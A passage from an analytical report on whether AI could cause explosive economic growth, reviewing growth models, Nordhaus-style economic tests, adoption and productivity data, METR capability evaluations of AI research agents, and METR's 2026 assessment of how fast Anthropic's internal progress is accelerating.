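Growth can explode in their model once no weak links remain. Automating the production of all goods leads to what they call a Type I explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but output stays finite. Automating all research leads to a Type II explosion, which ends in a mathematical singularity. They also found ways to get a singularity without complete automation, or without an intelligence explosion.

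A Type I explosion can be slow. Suppose machines do all the work and never wear out, technology improves by 2 per cent a year, and investment in new machines adds another 4 per cent to output in the first year. The economy grows by 6 per cent at first and by 10 per cent after 35 years. It takes almost a century to reach 30 per cent. We therefore can't tell from the word "explosion" in an economic model whether there would be time to prepare.

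Some historical evidence supports the idea of weak links. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones, one of the three economists, notes that the American economy has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, a period that includes electrification and the whole history of computing. A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s, but its user isn't 100 million times as productive. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* cites a study of American data by Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson, which found that uneven innovation across industries has slowed overall productivity growth. Jones still thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, though he expects weak links to slow the acceleration.

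But firms would pay most to automate the weak links, the tasks that hold up production. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey objects on these grounds to a related model by Jones and Tonetti, which spreads innovation evenly over all tasks. He adds that economists could update the model to include AI that improves itself. His objection is reasonable for tasks that are merely difficult. It is weaker where the delay comes from a law, a court or a patient's recovery, because more spending on research may not shorten that delay.

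### The case for growth of 30 per cent a year

Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed the arguments for and against explosive growth and found three main ones in favour. All three depend on AI that can replace human workers in most or all tasks.

The first is that an economy could then make its own workers. At present, twice as many machines don't produce twice as much, because there aren't enough people to run them. If companies could double their AI workers along with their machines, output would at least roughly double. Doubling research would also improve technology, though only by about 25 per cent for the American economy as a whole, where the returns to research effort (*r*) are about 0.32. Together, the two effects would raise output about 2.5-fold, so the economy could fund the next doubling sooner.

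This condition is much easier to meet than the one for the software feedback loop, which needs an *r* above 1. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth would accelerate even if doubling the machines and AI workers raised output by only a little over 60 per cent.

Their second argument doesn't depend on technological progress. If AI workers are cheap enough, companies can build them so quickly that output grows by more than 30 per cent a year. The maximum cost depends on how much of its income the economy invests. If it invests 20 per cent, a machine that does one person's work can cost at most about $15,000. Erdil and Besiroglu put the actual cost at roughly $15,000 too, based on the price of computing in 2023 and an estimate of how much computing a human brain does.

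If matching a person took ten times as much computing, the economy would have to invest its entire income to grow that fast. But they assumed a constant price for hardware, which has tended to get cheaper. They also found that a delay of a few years between investing and having the workers would lower the growth rate only slightly.

The third argument is that a burst of automation could raise output very quickly for a while, even if growth then returned to normal. In the earlier example, this would mean cutting human work from 100 hours to 7 within a decade.

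Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections to the case for explosive growth, including regulation, shortages of land and energy, difficulty in making AI do what people want, and customers who prefer things made by people. They take regulation seriously but think it would have to be worldwide and lasting to prevent explosive growth. They complain that many of the other objections come without numbers. Land is limited, for instance, but this matters only if the limit would stop growth before it reaches 30 per cent.

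They estimate about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100, but warn against confidence in that figure because no economy has ever been in the conditions their models describe. Davidson's earlier estimate was 30 per cent.

Erdil and Besiroglu disagree less than it seems with economists who think weak links will hold back growth. Aghion and his colleagues also find that growth explodes once AI can do every task. The two sides disagree about whether the last few essential tasks will take years or generations to automate, which can't be determined from either set of equations.

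### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

If growth were going to explode, there might be early signs in economic statistics. The Nobel laureate William Nordhaus looked for them in American data in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, published in 2021. In a 2015 version of the paper, he had already set out six tests and put the singularity at the point when growth passes 20 per cent a year.

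He began with a model in which computers and software improve by 10 per cent a year and can replace labour fairly easily. Not much happens for decades, as capital (machines, buildings and software) slowly takes a larger share of income. After about 70 years, growth exceeds the range of his chart. The tests are for the changes that should appear before growth rises that sharply.

| Expected sign | What Nordhaus found |
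|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | No. It averaged 1.3 per cent a year from 1949 to 2014 and drifted slightly down |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, by almost half a percentage point a year after 2000 |
| Capital goods get cheaper at an increasing rate, compared with wages | No. The yearly fall was 1.5 per cent in the 1990s and 0.5 per cent from 2000 to 2012 |
| Capital grows much faster than output | No. It grew slightly more slowly |
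| Information technology and research make up more of all capital | Yes, because of software and research. The share of computing equipment fell |
| Wages rise faster | No. They rose 2.0 per cent a year in the 1990s and 1.1 per cent from 2000 to 2013 |

A seventh test was whether consumers were spending a growing share of their money on the goods whose prices fall fastest, which could also accelerate growth. Nordhaus found that they had shifted slightly the other way, which slowed growth by at most a tenth of a percentage point a year.

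Even the two positive results suggested a long wait. In his model, growth passes 20 per cent when capital receives about 80 per cent of income. At the rate of increase he measured, capital's share would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. But extending the past trend assumes that AI will affect the economy no more suddenly than computers did, which people who expect an intelligence explosion deny.

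Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates the exercise every month. Its researchers kept three of the six tests in Nordhaus's published version and added others, for a total of 12. They dropped the ratio of capital to output because they weren't sure which way it should move. Nordhaus expected capital to outgrow output, but they think that output would eventually outgrow capital. On 1 July 2026 their results were:

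- **Strong evidence (2):** capital's share of income, and the share of software and research in business capital.
- **Mild evidence (4):** real interest rates, electricity generation, and two measures of the weight of computers and software in the capital stock.
- **Neutral (6):** growth in output, two measures of productivity growth, total energy use, and two measures of how much of the money spent on a product ends up with the owners of capital, all the way down its supply chain.

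The researchers see "no decisive evidence" of a transformation. If anything, their method favors finding one, because it compares each figure with what they would expect if it had fluctuated around its 2010 level. A trend that began long before modern AI and simply continued can therefore count as strong evidence, and both of the strong results are trends of this kind. Output and productivity, the measures that would matter most in an explosion, show nothing unusual.

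Two weeks later, economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, warned in *We Must Act Now* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026) that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and far more quickly. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the lab and works on the tracker, helped organise the warning. The two positions are consistent because the warning concerns AI much more powerful than any that has affected the statistics so far.

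### A century of progress in a decade

Technology could advance extremely fast without an intelligence explosion. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought calculate that AI could produce a century of technological progress in ten years even if the software feedback loop never takes off. They use the same kind of equation that economists use for software, with figures for the whole economy:

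1. Research effort has grown by about 4 per cent a year, and this has raised productivity by about 1.25 per cent a year. Researchers duplicate some of each other's work (λ = 0.75), and ideas get harder to find (β = 2.4).
2. For progress to run ten times as fast, research effort must first jump about 21-fold. It must then grow by 40 per cent a year to keep up with the growing difficulty. Over ten years, that comes to an increase of about 600-fold.
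3. Suppose AI already does as much research as all human researchers together. In their conservative case, software then becomes 2.5 times as efficient each year, and the computing power available to run AI doubles. AI's research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

A ten-million-fold increase in research effort is far more than the 600-fold increase needed, and MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that it would produce over 300 years of progress. By the same arithmetic, software wouldn't need to improve at all to reach the 600-fold increase. If computing power doubled every year, it would multiply research effort about a thousandfold in ten years, which is just enough.

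The weakest step is the assumption that more thinking produces more technology at the usual rate. Research also requires physical work and equipment, such as trials for a new drug or a furnace for a new alloy. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by giving physical work and equipment a 30 per cent share in research. This raises the increase in thinking needed for a century of progress in a decade from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, still well below ten million. But their formula lets extra thinking keep replacing experiments indefinitely. If the two were complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and the same 30 per cent share, no amount of thinking could raise effective research more than 3.3-fold, which is far too little to produce a century of progress in a decade.

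In a footnote, they try another version in which some research steps have to wait for earlier ones. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then makes progress only about 13 times as fast, even without allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that in this version "the case no longer seems clear".

MacAskill and Moorhouse have some good replies. AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of thought on choosing and designing each experiment, reanalyze old data, or replace some experiments with simulations. Mathematics and computer science could also advance quickly even if medicine did not, though rapid progress in mathematics might do little for the economy if what people need is better medicines or cheaper houses. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. Their calculation is better evidence for a large acceleration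 than for that particular number.

Even a full century of productivity growth compressed into ten years would not by itself be explosive growth. At 1.25 per cent a year, an economy becomes about 3.5 times as productive in a hundred years. Doing so in ten years would require productivity growth of 13 per cent a year. Output would grow by 30 per cent a year only if machines and AI workers multiplied as well.

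A century of progress in ten years would still be very hard to govern. At ten times the historical pace, the 13-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. But the ten years would start only after AI matches the world's researchers, and possibly a few years later. Governments could use the time before then to prepare.

### How quickly people put AI to use

Inventions change the economy only when people use them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to spread through the economy, as electricity did. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came some forty years after the first power stations, once owners had redesigned their factories around electricity and reorganised the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially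 slowly in fields such as medicine, where mistakes can cause serious harm and regulators want evidence that a system is safe.

Surveys show that many people have tried AI but it does only a small part of their work. According to The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an article from *The Economist*, one group of researchers estimated that US AI use rose from about 30 per cent at the end of 2024 to 36 per cent a year later. Only about 13 per cent of working-age adults used AI every day. The share of working hours that involved generative AI rose from 4.1 per cent in late 2024 to 5.7 per cent in mid-2025. If AI had doubled what people got done in those hours, it would have raised total output by less than 6 per cent.

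More recent surveys conflict even on whether the use of AI at work is rising. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* lists one that found a fall and two that found it still rising towards 50 per cent. American firms use AI more than firms elsewhere but don't expect their use to grow much, while British, German and Australian firms expect theirs to.

Productivity figures can also be read in different ways. Fortune (2026) reports Brynjolfsson's estimate that American productivity grew by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly twice the 1.4 per cent average of the previous decade. He thinks firms have finished an early phase of investing in AI and are starting to see the benefits. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the recent figures with 2009, when productivity rose because firms cut labour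 faster than output fell. In the boom of the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth rose to about 5 per cent a year. By July 2026 the Stanford tracker showed no break in productivity growth. Even at the rate Brynjolfsson estimates, output per hour would take 26 years to double.

The evidence so far fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the wider economy. Their argument applies much less well to AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research almost immediately. Slow adoption elsewhere would give governments more time to help people who lose their jobs, but not more time to prepare for what the companies' most advanced models could do.

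### What economic data can show about an explosion inside a few companies

Economic data would show very little of an intelligence explosion confined to a few companies, and only late. Statisticians usually value the research a company does for itself at what it costs, because nobody buys it. If AI made the researchers ten times as productive on the same budget, the recorded value of their research would not change. Sales would eventually rise, but an extra $30 billion would be only 0.1% of the roughly $30 trillion American economy.

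Investment is a better early signal, because companies spend before the results arrive. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter start from the $380 billion that the five largest American technology firms invested in 2025. The firms are likely to spend about twice as much in 2026, and they risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match. Wachter and Wachter calculate that such spending makes sense if the firms expect a boom that makes the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive, with a good chance of another boom later. According to Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*, average growth in their model rises from 2 to 7 per cent a year.

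That forecast is remarkable, though far below 30 per cent. It is only as reliable as the judgement of the people spending the money. Companies may invest because they fear falling behind a rival, and investors have funded booms that never came. High investment would look much the same whether executives expected an intelligence explosion or just many more customers.

Economic data also arrive late. Statisticians publish their first estimate of a quarter's output about a month after the quarter ends, then revise it for years. The government first reported that the American economy had added 584,000 jobs in 2025. In February 2026 it cut that figure to 181,000, and Brynjolfsson's estimate of a productivity surge relied on the revision. If a six-month intelligence explosion had begun in January 2025, it would have ended more than half a year before the revised figure came out.

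## Tests of how much AI research AI systems can do

Evaluators can test an AI model as soon as they have access to it, long before it could affect economic statistics. On 20 November 2026, METR published a new round of such tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues assessed publicly available models on abilities that matter for AI research, and concluded that these abilities are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

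METR used to rely mostly on tasks with a clear right answer. It has now added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer, and others that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that need judgement than on coding. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

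The first of those failures matters more here because designing tests is part of AI research. How serious it is depends on how often the same researchers would find a colleague's proposal useful.

### The time horizon

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it, and the model may be much quicker. METR times people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the model's success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

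A long horizon doesn't make a model reliable. If the odds of success halve each time the length of a task doubles, a model with a 12-hour horizon would complete 80 per cent of three-hour tasks and a third of 24-hour tasks. It would reach 99 per cent success only on tasks that take a person about seven minutes or less.

The horizon has grown from about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to roughly three and a half hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In its first analysis, in March 2025, METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months over six years. More recently, it has doubled about every four months.

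Time-horizon estimates have become very uncertain for the strongest models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind the original measure took people eight hours or less. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the margin of error for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. For a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that anything above 16 hours was unreliable with the tasks METR then had.

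A simple case shows why. Suppose the longest tasks in a test take 16 hours and a model completes 80 per cent of them. Its horizon is somewhere beyond 16 hours, but the answer depends on how steeply success would fall on tasks that nobody has given it:

| If tasks get twice as long, the odds of success fall to… | 50 per cent horizon |
|---|---|
| a quarter | 32 hours |
| a half | 64 hours |
| about 70 per cent of what they were | 256 hours |

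If the horizon doubles every four months, the highest and lowest of these figures are a year of progress apart. A government that planned to act when the horizon reached a certain length could therefore act a year early or late without knowing it.

Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to make. To time a month-long task, METR has to pay a skilled person for a month, and several people if it wants a dependable average. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a member of METR's staff guessed that the horizon on software tasks would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026, and that colleagues might struggle to create tasks to measure it.

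The human times are another source of error. METR's original method treats the average time of the people who completed a task as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis without that assumption. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the recent pace, horizons grow by that factor in about five months. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

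The growth rate is therefore more trustworthy than the horizon of any one model. It may still have a bias that ErnestScribbler could not test: METR may have had more skilled people do the harder tasks. If so, the times recorded for those tasks are too short relative to the others, and the horizon is growing faster than it appears.

### How far the tasks resemble research

Even an exact horizon would describe only the kinds of tasks METR uses. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the graph is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. He cites METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones: a program can score every task, no task involves working or competing with other agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource or punish mistakes. He also objects that METR used a small and biased sample of people to measure how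 long the tasks take humans.

These are good reasons not to assume that an AI system with a 12-hour horizon can do any 12-hour job, but Witkin goes too far in dismissing the trend, which isn't limited to one set of software tasks. In July 2025, METR looked at nine other benchmarks, covering areas such as scientific reasoning, mathematics and self-driving, and found broadly similar rates of improvement.

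In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam makes the narrower criticism that tests a machine can mark favour clear-cut tasks, and therefore overestimate how long a task AI can complete in real research. The gap appears to be large. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents at the company completed only 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, well after METR had measured horizons of 12 hours and more.

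Programming is one example of how the gap arises. In August 2025, METR reported that AI often wrote programs that passed automatic tests but weren't ready to use, because of poor formatting, code quality or test coverage. An evaluator who counts only passes gives the model full credit for these programs and leaves out the time a person needs to fix them.

Agents can already do very long tasks, though, when they have a precise target. In April 2026, METR described early results from MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing software, so the original program defines what the copy should do. The agents completed coding tasks that would take a person weeks, including rebuilding a 16,000-line program.

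Some AI research tasks have equally precise targets. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several where developers report that agents beat human experts or a human baseline. In one, agents searched for ways to train a small language model faster.

In another experiment on their list, Wen and colleagues (2026) had many agents work in parallel on an AI safety problem: training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. Safety researchers study this because people may one day have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are. The agents were scored on the strong model's performance, and they improved on the results of a limited human effort. If agents could speed up safety research as much as they speed up the rest of AI research, even a short preparation window would allow a lot of safety work. The experiment supports that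 hope only for safety problems where someone has already defined a way to score progress.

### Giving agents a whole research project

Most research has no such score. Some developers have instead submitted AI-written papers to conferences, where reviewers judge them without knowing who wrote them. A system called AI Scientist-v2 produced three manuscripts for a workshop in 2025, and one scored above the threshold for acceptance.

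Acceptance of an AI-written paper is weak evidence of research ability because reviewing is inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. Developers can also submit many papers and mention only those accepted. If each paper independently had a one-in-ten chance of acceptance, a developer submitting 20 would have an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted.

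Kirgis and colleagues designed a stricter test, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so it could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble the data it was built for. One of each paper's authors graded the agent's attempt as a conference reviewer would.

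The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional credit to rent chips for experiments, and full access to a computer and the web. People stepped in to fix a software bug, extend the original deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable draft.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines and produced complete papers. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to hit errors they could not resolve, so even people who work on AI had been too pessimistic.

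Both papers failed as research. The graders gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both rejections. The agents started with sensible ideas, close to those the human authors had first tried, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. They tried their most ambitious ideas first, so they ended up with their least interesting ones. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents spent less than half of their model budget.

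The agents could also consult AI reviewers. In 15 rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of rethinking the work.

If AI can recognise bad research before it can do good research, developers could train agents using its verdicts as the missing score. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. A fair test would include some good papers.

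Another reason for caution is that Kirgis and colleagues studied only two questions. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, might have preferred their own approach, and had co-authored the study. However, the faults were plain, and a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way on one of the questions. Both models already have successors, and a single test can't show how quickly agents are improving.

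An agent that could never get a paper accepted could still make its users far more productive. By Amdahl's law, a project in which engineering takes 80 per cent of the time would finish five times as fast if agents did the engineering instantly.

### Trials of how much faster people work

Researchers can measure how much AI helps people by randomly deciding which tasks they may use it for. METR did this in 2025 with experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects. The programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks where they could use AI. The tools dated from early 2025, before agents could do most of what they can do now, so the figure is a poor guide to the effect of current models.

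METR began a second trial that August, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. For the new group, METR (2026) estimated an effect of 4 per cent, with a margin of error from −15 to +9 per cent, which includes zero. METR still thinks that AI probably sped programmers up by late 2025, and that the trial missed much of the benefit because of who took part and which tasks they brought.

Every participant must do some work without AI, so participants may withhold the tasks where AI helps most. For example, a programmer might have ten one-hour tasks, where AI would cut four of them to 12 minutes and make no difference to the rest. Across all ten, AI would save about a third of her time. If she keeps those four out of the trial because she doesn't want to risk doing them by hand, the researchers will find no benefit. As AI becomes more useful, more people have reason to do this. When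 programmers run several agents at once, it is also no longer clear how long any one task took.

METR thought AI was probably speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, 2026). Some programmers report very large gains, but METR's first trial showed how unreliable such estimates can be.

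Even an accurate measurement of speed could mislead, because people change which tasks they do when AI makes some of them faster. In May 2026, METR distinguished between the speed-up on tasks people did before, the speed-up on the tasks they do now, and the increase in the value of their work. If AI lets a researcher make charts ten times as fast and she makes ten times as many, most of the extra charts may be worth very little. The increase in value is the measure that matters for the pace of AI progress, and it is the hardest of the three to measure.

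### Whether mathematics is a guide

In autumn 2026, AI succeeded at some extremely hard mathematical research. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It was 17.4 million lines long at first, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000.

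People who expect AI to do AI research next can point out that generations of mathematicians had failed to find a proof, so it is hard to maintain that AI can only recombine familiar methods. The mathematical results also weaken the common argument that AI lacks the creativity to do research. Most of the collaborators surveyed by Kirgis and colleagues pointed to a lack of creativity.

But Naam's objection to benchmarks applies to mathematics too, since a computer can check a proof. Reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, has driven the gains on such checkable tasks. Newsroom America notes that it is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as choosing a new research direction. Nobody could have checked the proof's 17.4 million lines by reading them, but Lean made it possible to trust the proof without understanding it. AI research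 has no equivalent tool for checking whether an idea is promising.

Mistakes can also cost more in AI research than in mathematics. An AI can discard a million failed proofs at little cost, but it may take an expensive training run to find out whether an idea that works in a small model also works in a large one. Mathematics is therefore a better guide to the parts of AI research that have quick, exact scores, such as making code run faster on the same chips, than to the rest. Progress in those parts alone could still strengthen the software feedback loop and considerably shorten the time left to prepare.

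### What the tests miss

In almost all of these tests, people choose the problem. The human authors wrote the questions for the shadow evaluations, and the Riemann hypothesis had been famous for well over a century. A researcher at an AI company also has to decide which of many possible questions is worth the next month of work and the chips it requires.

Tests are also much shorter than many research projects. Six days is long for an evaluation, but researchers may need months to find out whether a decision about how to train a large model was right. Longer tests would give results that are more out of date. If an evaluator gave agents a six-month project while companies released a new model every two months, the tested model would be three generations old by the end. Faster AI progress would leave it even further behind.

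Experts have to judge any work that a program can't grade, and this takes them a long time. Kirgis and colleagues limited themselves to two papers partly because each one took days to review. AI could help with the reviewing, but experts would first have to establish that its judgement was good.

Kirgis and colleagues also say they don't know how much the leading companies depend on this harder, open-ended research rather than on steadily improving well-defined scores. If most progress comes from improving scores, agents could automate much of the work even if they still can't write a publishable paper.

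## What records from inside the AI companies show

An AI company has far better evidence about its own research than outside testers do, because its staff can see how unreleased models score, how much compute experiments use and which tasks people hand over to AI. The most detailed outside look at such records came from METR, which worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its assessment on 5 November.

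Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and staff numbers, internal surveys, and interviews with about 15 employees. METR's full report was about 100 pages long before Anthropic removed parts of it, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR did not try the unreleased models itself, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Donations fund METR, and it takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies have given it access to their models and credit to run them, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

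Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR had previously thought a marked acceleration unlikely, because research gets harder as it advances and depends on compute. Anthropic could only have sped up much if something else had grown remarkably.

### How METR measured the pace

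Anthropic tracks its models with the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. This kind of index uses the results of many models on many tests to estimate each model's ability and each test's difficulty together. It can then compare an old model with a new one even if no single test suits both, because the old one fails all the hard tests and the new one passes all the easy ones. For models that Anthropic never released, METR could use the date on which most employees got access.

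Since October 2025, Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which would make the earlier one about 15.

METR also analysed the scores in other ways. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises how much the result changed.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
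|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same analysis with other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from other developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for October 2026 | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95 per cent interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models and the assumptions behind the index. Brinsa reports that changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed produces the range from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the versions in that range fit the data about equally well.

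Assumptions about how far apart tests are in difficulty can determine whether progress appears to speed up. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a company's best model scores 100, then 115 a year later and 144 the year after that. The yearly gain almost doubles, from 15 points to 29. If the hard tests are really closer together in difficulty than the index's scoring implies, and the easy ones further apart, the same three models might score 100, 120 and 142. They stay in the same order, but the gains are now 20 and 22 points, so progress barely speeds up.

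The figure of 1.4 has two possible explanations. Anthropic may have sped up more than its rivals, perhaps because it uses AI more in its research. Or it may have had an unusually slow period before October 2025 and then caught up, which would make the later increase look larger than it is. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, thinks catching up explains much of the acceleration visible in Anthropic's public models. METR lists the slow period among the reasons its own estimate could be too high.

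It also lists reasons why the estimate could be too low. Some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and the AECI has at times risen more slowly than the models' effects in the real world. But the index mostly covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so a doubled pace on it need not mean that AI is improving twice as fast at judgement or at choosing research directions, where AI was weakest in the previous section's tests.

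### A single jump or a lasting change

Anthropic's newest models could be better because the company found one large improvement, or because it now finds improvements faster. One year of scores may not be enough to tell which. If a much larger new model added 14 points at once and progress then continued at the old rate of 15 points a year, scores would rise 29 points in the first year, the same as if progress had sped up to 29 points a year. The difference would appear in the second year, when scores would rise only 15 points if the first year's gain had included a one-time jump.

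thezvi accepts that someone looking only at the public models could see a step up with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. The unreleased models make that view harder to defend. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three of them, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October 2026. METR thought these three models' scores made a lasting change in pace more plausible.

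Both could have happened. dprkay used an AI model to redraw METR's chart and found that a jump with Mythos, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, fit the points well. The exercise was informal and had few data points, but its result is a reasonable middle position. If it is right, part of last year's gain will not repeat, but the pace will stay well above the old one.

Suppose a government needs two years to bring in a safety measure. If AI progress jumped once and then returned to its old pace, AI would advance by about two years' worth at that pace in the meantime. If progress became twice as fast and stayed that way, AI would advance by about four years' worth, so the people drafting the measure would have to plan for much more capable systems.

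### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Companies also progress faster when they hire more people or buy more chips. METR is confident that growth in training compute does not explain why progress sped up, because compute did not start growing any faster.

Causes other than AI are harder to rule out. One employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025, but tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI.

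That percentage is for the end of the period, while the 1.9 is an average over the whole year, so the AI-attributable acceleration of about 1.7 calculated from them earlier is probably too high for the year as a whole. If AI's share had risen evenly from 30 to 80 per cent, it would have averaged 55 per cent, and the AI-attributable acceleration would have been about 1.5.

Naam cites Garicano and Imas's work on the rising cost of AI progress to argue that spending explains much of the acceleration. This does not directly contradict METR, which excluded only faster growth in *training* compute. A company can also spend more on staff, data, chips for experiments or running AI agents. Spending on agents supports both explanations, because it is an extra input and also how AI speeds up research.

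So far, AI has mostly assisted people in their work. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that with AI they now try far more of them. Employees also described early signs of AI working more autonomously. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, said in a statement that METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

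### Why doubled productivity does not double progress

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees reported on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive at their own work. That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express.

METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People voted by clicking an emoji, with little thought. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also explains that a gain for one person doesn't mean the whole company has sped up. In May, METR (2026) had already found that a more formal survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and partly because of how Anthropic had framed the questions. Writing about its own survey that month, METR (2026) called surveys flawed but useful.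 They are cheap and can cover questions that would be hard to study otherwise, but people are bad at answering complicated questions about quantities.

Even if the staff were right about their own productivity, the company would speed up by less. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait days for the chips to run it. Some progress also comes from larger training runs, and staff working faster does not make those runs larger.

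The table gives rough numbers for this, using assumptions from the models earlier in the report. The assumptions are that thinking and compute for experiments matter equally and can partly replace each other (σ = 1), and that better software accounts for half of overall progress and larger training runs for the other half. Compute for experiments and the size of training runs are also assumed to keep growing as before.

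| Staff productivity | Software progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

Doubling employees' productivity multiplies the rate of software progress by only the square root of two, or about 1.4. Since software accounts for half of overall progress, the overall rate rises by about a fifth. To double it, employees would have to become nine times as productive.

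On these assumptions, the 12-fold self-reports and METR's twofold estimate are compatible. But this is poor evidence for either figure, because small changes in the assumptions would make them incompatible. If compute were harder to replace, with σ at 0.5, no increase in productivity could more than double the rate of software progress, and overall progress could speed up at most 1.5-fold.

More careful estimates of productivity are much lower than 12. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which discusses Anthropic's earlier claim of a fourfold gain, gives a low-confidence guess that AI had sped up employees' work about 1.55-fold. It also suggests that informed people at Anthropic would put the figure closer to 1.5 than 4. In the table's terms, a 1.55-fold speed-up would raise overall progress by only about 12 per cent.

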